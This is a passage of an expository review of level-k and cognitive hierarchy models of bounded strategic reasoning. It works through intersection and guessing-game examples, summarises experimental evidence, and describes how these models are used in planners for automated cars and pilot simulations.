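# Level-k reasoning in game-theoretic planning, and the assumption that each agent keeps one reasoning model

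## Why a planner needs a model of how others reason

Level-k reasoning is a model of how agents (people, robots, software) decide when the outcome also depends on other agents' decisions. It gives each agent a finite depth of reasoning. A level-0 agent acts without reasoning about how others decide, and an agent at any higher level picks the action that is best if everyone else reasons at exactly one level lower. The model comes from experimental economics, where it helps explain why people in laboratory games often depart from what standard theory predicts. Engineers have since built it into planners, the programs that choose the movements of automated cars and other robots. Many of these planners also assume that an agent keeps the same way of reasoning for a whole encounter (one continuous interaction, such as one crossing of an intersection) or even for a series of encounters.

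A planner needs a model of how other agents reason because they react to what it does. For example, when a car on a slip road edges toward a gap in a busy lane, the driver behind the gap may brake to let it in or speed up to close the gap. The car's best action now depends on where that driver will be in three seconds, which in turn depends on what the car does. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, call this a space-sharing conflict, in which two or more road users apparently intend to occupy the same piece of road at the same time in the near future. They count a road user's behaviour as interactive if it would have been different without the conflict.

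### Forecasts that leave out the planner

Most driving software predicts what other drivers will do, then plans the car's path. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein et al., 2018) describes a pipeline in which one module predicts the paths of nearby drivers and the planner treats them as moving obstacles it cannot influence. The car then waits for a gap that is already large enough, because the planner cannot represent a driver who would make room. In dense traffic, such a gap may never appear. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

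More accurate forecasts are not enough if they leave out how the other driver would respond to the car's plan. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by running one planner with forecasts that changed with each candidate plan, and again with forecasts that did not. In 30 lane changes, the unresponsive forecasts lowered the score by 4.36 points from 89.07, mainly because the car made less progress along its route. In a larger set of scenarios that were hard for an older planner but less dependent on interaction, the two kinds of forecast scored almost the same. Thirty scenarios is a small sample, but the pattern is expected, because other drivers' behavior depends more on the car's plan in a lane change than on an open road.

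### Games, policies and decision processes

Game theory describes decisions that depend on each other. A game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff for each agent, which is a number assigned to every combination of actions. Higher payoffs are better. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can observe. An agent's best response is the action or policy with the highest payoff, given what the agent believes the others will do.

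Driving involves a sequence of decisions, and the standard model of such a sequence for a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. Solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that this method depends on stationarity, which means that the transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time.

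A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents, so the next state and each agent's rewards depend on the actions of all the agents together. An agent's optimal policy is then a best response to the others' policies and can change when theirs do. If the others follow fixed policies that the agent knows, their behaviour becomes part of the transition function, and the game reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process that the agent can solve alone. A model of how others reason is useful to a planner largely because it can supply those policies.

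### Two drivers at an intersection

The difficulty arises even in a game where each player makes one decision. Drivers A and B reach an unsignalled intersection at the same time, and each chooses Go or Yield without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Crossing first is worth 3 and crossing second is worth 1. If both wait, neither gets anywhere, and if both go, they crash.

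If A is certain that B will yield, A's best response is to go, which gives A 3 instead of 0. If A is certain that B will go, A's best response is to yield, which gives A 1 instead of −10. The same holds for B. Each driver's action is therefore a best response to the other's in two cases: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. Each case is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Both are pure equilibria because each driver picks one action for certain.

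Usually A is not certain. Suppose A believes that B will go with probability p.

- Going earns A an average of 3(1 − p) − 10p, which is 3 − 13p.
- Yielding earns A an average of 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p.

Going is better when 3 − 13p is greater than p, which means p is below 3/14, or about 21 percent. A should therefore go only if B is more than 11/14 likely to yield. Changing the payoff for a crash from −10 to −100 lowers the threshold for p to 3/104, or under 3 percent, so A would need to be nearly sure that B will yield before going.

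There is a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes with probability 3/14. Going and waiting then earn the same on average, so neither driver can gain by changing. Both drivers wait 62 percent of the time and crash 4.6 percent of the time. Each earns 3/14 on average, which is worse than the 1 that even the yielding driver gets in a pure equilibrium.

### Why equilibrium alone is a weak forecast

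A's planner can safely use B's half of an equilibrium as its prediction only if B expects the same equilibrium. This game has three equilibria, and the two pure ones are mirror images, with nothing in the payoffs to favour one over the other. If A's planner settles on "A goes, B yields" and B settles on "B goes, A yields", they crash, even though each is playing an equilibrium policy. If each settles on the equilibrium that favours the other, both sit still.

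Games with realistic models of motion also have multiple equilibria, and more of them as agents are added. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) simulated agents whose paths cross in open space, and started their solver from many different initial guesses. With two agents, the solutions fell into two groups according to who passed first, and the agent that passed first did slightly better. With three agents there were eight groups, one for each of the six possible passing orders and two in which the agents circled clockwise or anticlockwise without anyone having to stop. In a pursuit example from *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), the pursuer computes an equilibrium in which the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader computes one in which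 it turns left.

In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) gave simulated cars trajectories from different equilibria of the same game, and in most cases the cars collided. Almost every scenario still ended in a collision when each car solved the game again at every step, even though it could see the other failing to yield. The test was harsh because each car always chose the equilibrium that suited it best, but it shows that frequent replanning does not make the choice of equilibrium unimportant.

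Traffic rules exist partly to choose an equilibrium for drivers. Priority to the right would settle the intersection game if both drivers know the rule, agree that it applies, and expect each other to obey it. Without such a rule, a robot can try to infer the others' equilibrium from their movements. Peters and colleagues tested a robot that does this in 100 simulated three-agent encounters, and it lowered the costs of all three agents compared with a robot that stuck to an equilibrium picked at random. However, their simulated humans had already agreed on an equilibrium. Real people may not be playing one at all. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite several experiments in which people usually did not take the actions that equilibrium theory prescribes.

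However, a Nash equilibrium model can describe traffic reasonably well once its payoffs are fitted to real drivers. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted such a model to 819 vehicles recorded at four intersections in Washington, D.C. They tested it against rival models on 96 held-out vehicles, giving each model only the vehicles' routes. The equilibrium model was the most accurate, with a mean position error of 7.42 metres. Modelling how drivers respond to one another seems to have contributed only modestly to this accuracy. In cross-validation, the model was 0.33 metres more accurate than a version in which drivers planned independently. Khakpour and colleagues treat the equilibrium as a computational device and do not claim that drivers solve games.

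### The cost of solving the game in time

A planner also has to finish its calculation before the situation changes, often within a tenth of a second or so. The computation needed to solve a game over many time steps grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe all the vehicles together. For two cars on a highway, Fisac and colleagues needed eight such quantities. They cut these to four for the long-range part of the plan, which still left a grid of about 227,000 states, and they computed the solution in advance. Adding even one vehicle can make the calculation far slower. On a small racetrack map, Engle and colleagues' solver took a quarter of a second for two robots and almost nine minutes for three with the same distance to the goal. Tracking several equilibria also adds time. With five agents, Peters and colleagues needed 285 milliseconds to find one equilibrium from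 scratch and 3.2 seconds for an average planning step.

This objection is weaker than it was because solvers have become faster. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports computing equilibria for two vehicles, with 160 candidate strategies each, in under 50 milliseconds. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, spread the solver's work over successive planning steps and reached real-time performance in a simulated intersection crossing. In *PDO-Split*, Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) developed a solver that handles races between eight cars, and they have run it in real time on miniature cars. Its speed depends on the agents' shared interests outweighing their conflicts, which is a fair assumption for a highway merge but less so for a pursuit.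 *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) still describes equilibrium computation as intractable in dense traffic. A faster solver also doesn't resolve the mismatch between A and B, since each may still compute an equilibrium that the other doesn't share. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) still treats equilibrium selection as a long-standing problem, even for two vehicles on a three-by-three grid.

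### Where the probability can come from

At the intersection, A's only difficulty is finding a value for p. The main approaches to planning among other agents differ in how they find it.

Predict-then-plan methods estimate p from past data and hold it fixed, so a car that estimates p above 3/14 will always yield, even to a driver who would have stopped for it.

In a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, A commits to a move and assumes that B sees it and best responds. This assumption makes p zero as soon as A decides to go. When Fisac and colleagues used a planner that assumed the other driver would accommodate the car in this way, the car tried to merge before it had finished overtaking and crashed.

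Equilibrium solvers compute p together with A's own policy, though some only approximate the equilibrium. The solver in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, adjusts each agent's plan in turn to the other agents' plans and stops after a fixed number of rounds.

Bounded-depth models, which include level-k, limit how many rounds of reasoning each agent does. They start from an assumption about how an unreflective driver behaves and work out a few best responses from there. A can then get a value for p without assuming that B's expectations match its own, but A must know where B's reasoning starts and how many steps B takes.

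## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models defined

A level-k model needs a policy for the level-0 agent and a rule for getting from each level to the next. If π₀ is the level-0 policy, the higher levels follow from

πₖ = best response to πₖ₋₁, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A level-1 agent therefore best responds to π₀, and a level-2 agent to π₁. An agent with several equally good actions picks one at random. If the agents have different actions or payoffs, each needs its own policy at every level. A's level-2 policy is then the best response to B's level-1 policy, which is the best response to A's level-0 policy.

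The level-k recursion computes each policy from one it already has, whereas an equilibrium solver has to find A's and B's policies together. But the modeller has to supply the level-0 policy, π₀. Economists usually have the level-0 agent choose uniformly at random, while vehicle planners often start with a policy that more closely resembles driving.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. A good entrant has to guess what the average reader expects the average reader to choose, and Keynes thought some people reasoned several steps further.

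In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because otherwise a player who named the highest number could have improved their chances by naming a lower one.

Level-0 players choose at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, ignoring the small effect of the player's own number on the average. The guess first drops below 1 at level 10.

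In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this game in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round the average guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to the level-1 number (30 to 37) or the level-2 number (20 to 25), and few lay between those ranges. At most a tenth were at level 3 or deeper. People also responded to the multiplier, and their average guess fell to 27.05 when Nagel changed it to one-half and rose to 60.12 when it was four-thirds.

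About half the guesses fit neither level 1 nor level 2, and a tenth were above 67, even though a guess above 67 can never do better than 67. The best guess, given the other guesses, was about 25. A level-2 player would have come close to winning, and a player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost.

In 1994, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson sorted people by depth of reasoning, using ten games in which players choose a strategy from a small payoff table. According to Nagel's summary of their results, subjects either reasoned one or two steps deep or played the equilibrium.

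### Responding to a mixture of levels

A level-2 agent has a slightly odd view of the world. It thinks that everyone else is busy responding to level-0 agents, yet it expects to meet none itself. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, dropped this assumption. In their model a share f(k) of the population reasons at level k. A level-k agent knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but ignores anyone at its own level or above. Its belief that another agent is level h is

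gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h below k,

and it best responds to that mixture.

"A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games" uses a Poisson distribution for the share of people at each level, f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, where τ is the average level in the population. The paper argues that each extra step of reasoning strains working memory, so the ratio of f(k) to f(k−1) should shrink as k grows. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the distribution is Poisson. The paper suggests τ = 1.5 as a general-purpose guess, which makes 22 percent of people level-0, 33 percent level-1, 25 percent level-2 and 13 percent level-3.

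With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player in the guessing game gives level-0 players a weight of 0.4 and level-1 players a weight of 0.6. The player expects an average of 40 and names 26.7 instead of 22.2. Level-3 players name 23.9, and higher levels name numbers just over 22. Even the highest-level players stay well above 0 because they expect many others to think less. The predicted population average is 33.5, not far from what Nagel observed.

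The best-fitting value of τ varies with who is playing. Across 24 groups who played versions of the guessing game, Camerer and colleagues estimated values from 0 to about 5, including 1.0 for a group of chief executives and 3.7 for game theorists. For about half the groups, the confidence interval contained 1.5.

In *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) combine level-k and cognitive hierarchy in one formula. They multiply each share f(h) by t^(k−h), where t is between 0 and 1, then scale the weights to sum to 1. Setting t to 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy belief. As t approaches 0, all the weight moves to level k−1, giving the level-k belief. Values in between describe an agent that mostly sees others who think almost as deeply as it does and assumes they are typical.

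### The intersection game, level by level

In the intersection game, A should go only if the probability p that B goes is below 3/14, or about 0.214. Suppose a level-0 driver always goes. A level-1 driver then sets p to 1 and yields. A level-2 driver expects the other to yield, sets p to 0 and goes. The pattern continues, with even-level drivers going and odd-level drivers yielding.

| | B is level-0 | B is level-1 | B is level-2 |
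|---|---|---|---|
| **A is level-0** | Crash (−10, −10) | A crosses first (3, 1) | Crash (−10, −10) |
| **A is level-1** | B crosses first (1, 3) | Both wait (0, 0) | B crosses first (1, 3) |
| **A is level-2** | Crash (−10, −10) | A crosses first (3, 1) | Crash (−10, −10) |

Two level-1 drivers deadlock because each waits for the other to go, and two level-2 drivers collide because each is sure that the other will stop. Drivers get through smoothly only if one's level is even and the other's is odd. A planner that misjudges the other driver's level by one therefore predicts the opposite action, while one that is wrong by two still predicts the right action. If level-0 drivers always yield instead of always going, every level switches its action.

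The cognitive hierarchy model predicts different behavior for the level-2 driver. A level-1 driver still yields. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 driver believes that the other driver is level-0 with probability 1/(1 + τ) = 0.4, and otherwise level-1. Only a level-0 driver would go, so p is 0.4. This is well above the threshold, so the level-2 driver yields.

A level-3 driver expects levels 1 and 2 to yield and gives level 0 a weight of 0.276. That weight is 0.239 for a level-4 driver and falls towards e^(−1.5), or about 0.223, as the level rises. It stays above 0.214, so every level from 1 upwards yields, and two level-2 drivers now deadlock instead of crashing.

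That result only barely holds. If τ is above 1.54, drivers at the highest levels go. If level-0 drivers choose at random instead of always going, a level-2 driver puts p at 0.2 and goes even at τ = 1.5. Yielding is more robust when a crash is worse. With a crash payoff of −100, drivers at every level from 1 up yield for any τ up to about 3.5.

The model predicts that 22 percent of all drivers go, which is close to the 21 percent in the mixed equilibrium. This match is a coincidence of the payoffs. With a crash payoff of −100, fewer than 3 percent of drivers go in the mixed equilibrium, but the cognitive hierarchy model still predicts 22 percent because its level-0 drivers ignore payoffs. Assuming that level-0 drivers are reckless therefore fixes the share of reckless drivers in advance.

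### Making costly errors less often

People do not always choose the best action, and they seem to slip more often when a slip is cheap. Quantal response builds this in. An agent that expects an action a to earn u(a) chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / Σ exp(λ u(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the agent's actions. The number λ is called the precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it comes ever closer to always best responding.

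In the intersection game with λ = 0.2, a driver who is sure the other will go earns 1 by yielding and −10 by going, and mistakenly goes 10 percent of the time. A driver who is sure the other will yield earns 3 by going and 0 by waiting, and needlessly waits 35 percent of the time. A value of λ is meaningful only for a given unit of payoff, since the same λ gives different behaviour if payoffs are in cents instead of dollars.

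Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model, now known as quantal level-k, combines quantal response with the level-k recursion. Each level responds quantally to the level below and expects that level to make errors too. At λ = 0.2, if level-1 drivers go 10 percent of the time, a level-2 driver who knows this goes only 58 percent of the time. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) extends quantal level-k to a two-player Markov game, where each level has a whole policy instead of a single action.

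In the quantal cognitive hierarchy model, each agent responds quantally to the mixture of all lower levels. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, ran experiments to separate quantal response from cognitive hierarchy. They found that people's errors depend on payoffs, and that in some games people underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs.

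### When the recursion settles and when it cycles

In a game with finitely many actions, the level-k recursion eventually repeats, because each pair of policies depends only on the pair one level down and the recursion can produce only finitely many pairs. It then either stays at one pair or cycles through several. If it stays at one pair, each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In the intersection game, the recursion cycles with period two.

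With a continuous range of actions, the recursion can also approach an equilibrium without reaching it, as the guesses in the two-thirds game approach 0. When the multiplier is four-thirds, everyone naming 0 and everyone naming 100 are both equilibria, and the starting point determines which one the recursion reaches. Starting from 50, it climbs to 66.7 and 88.9, then stops at 100. The recursion can also diverge when an equilibrium exists. If each agent's best response is 10 minus twice the other's action, the equilibrium is 10/3, but starting from 0 gives 10, −10, 30, −50 and so on.

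Level-k gives implausible forecasts when its predicted choices cycle from level to level. Camerer and colleagues discuss a game in which firms simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Level-1 firms expect half the others to enter, so they enter only if there is room for more than half. Level-2 firms enter only if there is room for less than half, and higher levels continue to alternate between these two rules. In experiments, entry rises fairly smoothly with the room available. The cognitive hierarchy model reproduces this because higher-level firms enter when they expect lower levels to leave room, though it also predicts a small dip in entry near the halfway point once τ exceeds about 1.25.

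Camerer and colleagues show that increasing τ brings the cognitive hierarchy model to equilibrium if players can find the equilibrium by eliminating dominated actions in a finite number of rounds. A dominated action is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In other games, increasing τ does not always lead to equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues also show that once one level plays a pure equilibrium action, every higher level does too.

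Errors can damp a loop. In the intersection game with λ = 0.2, quantal level-k drivers go 10 percent of the time at level 1, 58 percent at level 2 and 26 percent at level 3. The swings shrink at higher levels, and the rate settles at about 38 percent. This is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent responds quantally to the others' actual behaviour. At λ = 0.5, errors are too rare to damp the loop, and the rate keeps alternating between about 80 percent and 2 percent from one level to the next.

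### Predicting how people play the first time

Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to five sets of experiments that included 33 games with small payoff tables, 22 games with mixed equilibria and a market-entry game. The median estimate of τ was 1.55, and the model fitted better than Nash equilibrium in every set. They also calculated how much a player would earn by best responding to each theory's forecasts, which is close to what a planner needs to know. For this they estimated τ from four sets and applied it to the fifth. Best responding to the cognitive hierarchy forecasts would have gained a player between 17 and 71 percent of the extra earnings available to someone who knew how people had chosen. Best responding to the equilibrium forecasts would have gained at most 39 percent, and in one set the player would have earned less than the subjects did.

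The model also clearly fails in some games. In three of Stahl and Wilson's games, many people chose an equilibrium action that level-by-level reasoning never reaches. The model fit these games best with τ set to 0, which treats everyone as choosing at random. In a guessing game with only two players, the lower number always wins, so everyone from level 1 upwards should name 0, but far fewer people did so than the model predicts.

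Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, ran a broader and stricter comparison. They pooled ten published datasets covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 individual choices. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games, scored it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this with many different splits. The score was the probability each model assigned to the choices people made.

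In 82 percent of the games, at least one person chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add a chance that players choose at random before they could test equilibrium against the data. The fitted value of that chance was well over half. Even when they picked the best-fitting equilibrium after seeing what people chose, it did significantly worse than quantal level-k on six of the ten datasets.

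Plain level-k and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model predicted about equally well on most datasets, so it seems to matter little whether agents respond to one lower level or to all of them. Allowing for errors, with those that lose more payoff being less likely, mattered more. On the pooled data, the cognitive hierarchy model made people's choices about 10⁹⁰ times as likely as random guessing did. The ratio was 10¹⁰⁹ for quantal level-k, which has five parameters, and 10¹¹⁰ for a quantal cognitive hierarchy model with only two, λ and τ. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend this two-parameter model.

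These ratios look enormous because they multiply over more than a thousand choices. For a typical single choice, even the recommended model gave the action the person took at most about 20 percent more probability than random guessing would. The improvement is small partly because people choose differently in the same game, and no model of the population can remove that variation.

The comparison also casts doubt on τ = 1.5. For the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, Wright and Leyton-Brown put τ between 0.70 and 0.76. In the intersection example, lowering τ from 1.5 to 0.73 raises the share of level-0 drivers, and therefore the probability that B goes, from 22 to 48 percent. In their recommended model τ is 1.12, which makes a third of people level-0. A share that large could mean that the model is missing something and treating it as random play, but the share stayed high in models that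 allowed for errors separately. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore think non-strategic behaviour may really be common.

A better description of level-0 behaviour improves the forecasts. In *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) replaced random choice with a weighted combination of four simple features of each action, which made several iterative models much more accurate. If the aim is only to predict, a neural network does better still. *ElementaryNet* (2025) names GameNet, a network from 2016, as the most accurate model of one-shot play.

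All this evidence comes from people choosing once, usually from a short list of actions with the payoffs displayed. In three-quarters of the games in the pooled data, each player had exactly three actions. The evidence supports limited reasoning depth as a better first guess than equilibrium, but a highway merge lasts several seconds, and each driver can watch the other throughout.

### What a reasoning level does not imply

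These models don't require people to run the recursion in their heads. A guess of 33 in the guessing game fits level 1, but it could also come from a hunch that the answer is around a third. Nagel asked subjects to explain their choices and found that their comments seemed to support the step-by-step account. Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that iterated reasoning is a real mental process, but the models' forecasts would be just as accurate if it were not. A single action may also fit several levels, so a driver who yields at the intersection could be level-1, level-3 or just cautious.

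A person's reasoning level can be lower than their capacity, which is the most steps they could carry out. Someone who can follow the guessing game all the way to 0 may still name 22 because they expect everyone else to name 33. Camerer and colleagues explain limited depth by working memory and overconfidence, so in their account people stop because they cannot go further or do not realise that others have. People's choices alone do not show which explanation is right. The difference matters for planning because a driver who stopped by choice can go deeper once they see that the other driver has.

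Level-0 agents need not exist. Some researchers set their share of the population to zero and treat them only as what level-1 agents imagine. The definitions also don't fix τ across games or groups of people, or imply that someone who plays at level 2 in one game will do so in the next.

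## Level-k policies for encounters that unfold over time

When drivers keep adjusting to each other, a level-k model needs a policy for each level instead of the single action that was enough in the intersection game.

### Pilots who decide once

An early engineering model, in Lee and Wolpert's *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), avoided this problem by giving each pilot a single decision. It simulates two pilots whose aircraft may be about to collide. A cockpit system called TCAS detects the danger and instructs each pilot to climb, descend or level off. Its designers assumed that a pilot waits five seconds and then follows the instruction precisely. Lee and Wolpert cite a study of the Boston area in which pilots did this only 13 percent of the time. In 64 percent of cases they moved in the right direction but less promptly or less sharply than instructed,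 and in 23 percent they went the opposite way.

In the model, a pilot picks a vertical speed on receiving the first TCAS instruction and keeps it for the rest of the encounter. The pilot wants to stay far from the other aircraft but dislikes changing course and, to a lesser degree, disobeying TCAS. A level-0 pilot draws a speed at random from a wide bell curve centered on the instructed speed. All the simulated pilots are level-2. Each considers five randomly drawn speeds, samples ten versions of what the other pilot might see and do, and chooses the speed with the best average result.

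Lee and Wolpert simulated 1,800 encounters for each setting of the model. Making the pilots' own view of the situation noisier brought the aircraft closer together than making the TCAS sensors noisier by the same factor. They also tested instructions to turn left or right, which TCAS does not give. The aircraft passed further apart when the system chose the second aircraft's turn by simulating the outcomes than when it told both aircraft to hold their heading. Lee and Wolpert set the model's parameters by hand and caution that the findings need checking against data. They also discarded encounters in which TCAS revised its instruction, because pilots in the model make only one decision and cannot respond to a second instruction.

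### Freezing the other agents' policies

If the pilot model treated every moment of the encounter as another decision, the computation time for level-2 reasoning would grow with the square of the number of decisions, so 100 moments would take roughly 10,000 times as long as one. *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Wolpert and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by having each agent choose a policy at the start and follow it throughout. A level-k agent picks the policy that does best against the others' level k−1 policies. Because those policies are already fixed, the other agents can be treated as part of the environment, and each level is an ordinary Markov decision process.

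For two agents, A and B, the recursion looks like this. In state s, A takes action a and B takes action b. The Markov game gives A a reward r(s, a, b) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). Let β(b | s) be the probability that B's level k−1 policy picks b in state s. Averaging over B's actions gives A's own reward and transition functions:

rₖ(s, a) = Σ_b β(b | s) r(s, a, b)

Pₖ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b β(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

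A's level-k policy picks, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum in

Vₖ(s) = max_a [rₖ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ Pₖ(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′)],

where Vₖ(s) is the most total reward A can expect from state s onward, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Solving the same problem for B, with A's level k−1 policy frozen, gives B's level-k policy. Both then serve as the frozen policies for level k+1.

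An agent with a fixed policy can still react to what other agents do. Suppose B's level-0 policy is to brake nine times in ten when a car noses into its lane. A's level-1 calculation then treats nosing in as a move that opens a gap with probability 0.9. The calculation also assumes that B keeps the same policy throughout the encounter. If B changes its policy partway through, A's policy is a best response to one that B no longer follows.

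Lee and colleagues applied the method to a simulated power grid, where an operator tries to hold the voltage steady while an intruder who controls part of the equipment tries to disturb it. Each encounter lasts 100 steps, but each side solves for only one policy per level. Neither side sees the full state, so the policies take in what an agent observes and a short summary of what it remembers.

### Simulated drivers on a highway

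In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) used the same recursion to simulate drivers on a three-lane highway, so that engineers could test automated cars before putting them on real roads. Each driver observes the car directly ahead and the nearest cars ahead and behind in each neighbouring lane. It classifies each car as close, medium or far, and each gap as closing, steady or opening. With the driver's own lane, this makes 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible observations. A driver can hold its speed, accelerate or brake at either of two strengths, or change lanes. The reward puts a weight of 10,000 on keeping other cars out of the driver's safety zone, 5 on speed, and 1 each on headway and effort.

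The level-0 driver brakes if the car in front is too close or getting closer, and otherwise carries on. It never changes lanes. To produce a level-1 driver, Li and colleagues surrounded one learning driver with level-0 drivers and improved its policy by trial and error. They then surrounded a new learner with level-1 drivers to get level 2, and stopped there because people in experiments rarely reason at level 3.

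Li and colleagues tested both policies in 10,000 runs of 200 seconds for each number of cars on the road. Other cars entered the level-2 driver's safety zone more often than the level-1 driver's. But the level-2 driver was in level-1 traffic and the level-1 driver was in level-0 traffic, so the result doesn't show that deeper reasoning is more dangerous. Li and colleagues suggest that level-1 traffic is harder to predict, and level-1 drivers, unlike level-0 drivers, change lanes. The level-1 policy never encountered a car cutting in during training, so it wasn't prepared for a road full of level-1 drivers, where this would happen often.

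Once a policy exists, any number of simulated agents can use it. *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) mixes pilots from levels 0 to 2 with unmanned aircraft that follow collision-avoidance algorithms. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019) describes a scenario of this kind with 180 pilots.

### Planning one second at a time

City intersections have far more possible states than a highway. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) say in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* that there are too many for this kind of training, so they use receding-horizon planning instead. A car plans a short way ahead from its current state, carries out only the first step, and then plans again.

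Every quarter of a second, a car chooses one of six actions: hold speed, accelerate, brake, brake hard, turn left or turn right. It looks four steps ahead, so it has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible plans for the next second. A predicted collision costs 1,000 points, leaving the road costs 500, and coming too close to another car costs 100. Progress and speed earn much less. Planning goes as follows:

1. For each car, find the level-0 plan, which scores best if every other car stays parked where it is now.
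2. Find each car's level-1 plan, which scores best if the others follow their level-0 plans.
3. Find each car's level-2 plan, which scores best if the others follow their level-1 plans.
4. Carry out the first action of the plan for the car's own level. A quarter of a second later, observe where everyone is and start again.

Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each 6 metres from the centre and travelling at 4 metres per second. With the car sizes that Tian and colleagues use, the cars collide if both are within 3.5 metres of the centre at the same time. For simplicity, this example leaves out steering.

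- A level-0 car sees a parked car that is not in its way, so it speeds up. At the model's top speed of 5 metres per second, it would be 1.3 metres from the centre after one second.
- A level-1 car expects the other to do this and has to stay at least 3.5 metres back. It must brake hard immediately, because even a quarter-second delay would be too long.
- A level-2 car expects the other to brake hard, so it speeds up.

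As in the intersection game, a level-1 car and a level-2 car get through safely. Two level-2 cars both speed up, and by the time they plan again, each is 5 metres away, moving at 4.6 metres per second, and unable to stop in time. Two level-1 cars both brake. When they plan again, each still expects the other to speed up, because the level-0 plan depends on where the cars are now and not on how they have behaved, so they end up waiting for each other. Tian and colleagues saw both crashes and deadlocks in their simulations, though they chose starting positions that would produce these outcomes and note that same-level pairs often get through.

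Replanning updates the cars' positions but not the assumption about the other driver's level. A planner can revise that assumption only if it also compares the other car's actions with what a driver at each level would have done.

Unlike the policy recursion, this planner keeps the other car's predicted plan fixed over the one-second horizon, whatever the planning car is considering. A level-2 car expects the other to brake, but it cannot work out that edging forward would make the other brake sooner. Over that second, it reverts to predicting first and then planning, although it bases the prediction on reasoning about the other driver.

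### What the recursion saves

If each car has 1,296 possible plans, an exhaustive search for two cars must check 1,296², or about 1.7 million, combinations. For three cars, it must check about 2.2 billion. A level-2 car facing one other car needs only three searches, for its own level-0 plan, the other car's level-1 plan and its own level-2 plan, so it checks 3,888 plans. With three cars, it needs six searches and checks 7,776 plans.

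This comparison somewhat overstates level-k's advantage, since a good equilibrium solver doesn't check every combination. Looking further ahead also takes much more computation with both methods. Planning two seconds ahead instead of one raises each search from 1,296 plans to 1.7 million. Tian and colleagues needed fast simulations, so they trained a neural network in advance to reproduce the planner's choices.

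The saving also depends on reusing results. In the pilot model, every pilot works through every other pilot's reasoning from scratch, so three pilots at level 3 need 21 rounds of sampling. Computing each pilot's behaviour once per level would take nine rounds. Lee and colleagues made this reuse possible by assuming that agent A's idea of how agent B reaches level 1 is the same as B's own.

### Choosing a level-0 policy

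*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model of roundabout driving in which a level-0 driver follows a fixed heuristic, but this does not settle what the heuristic should be.

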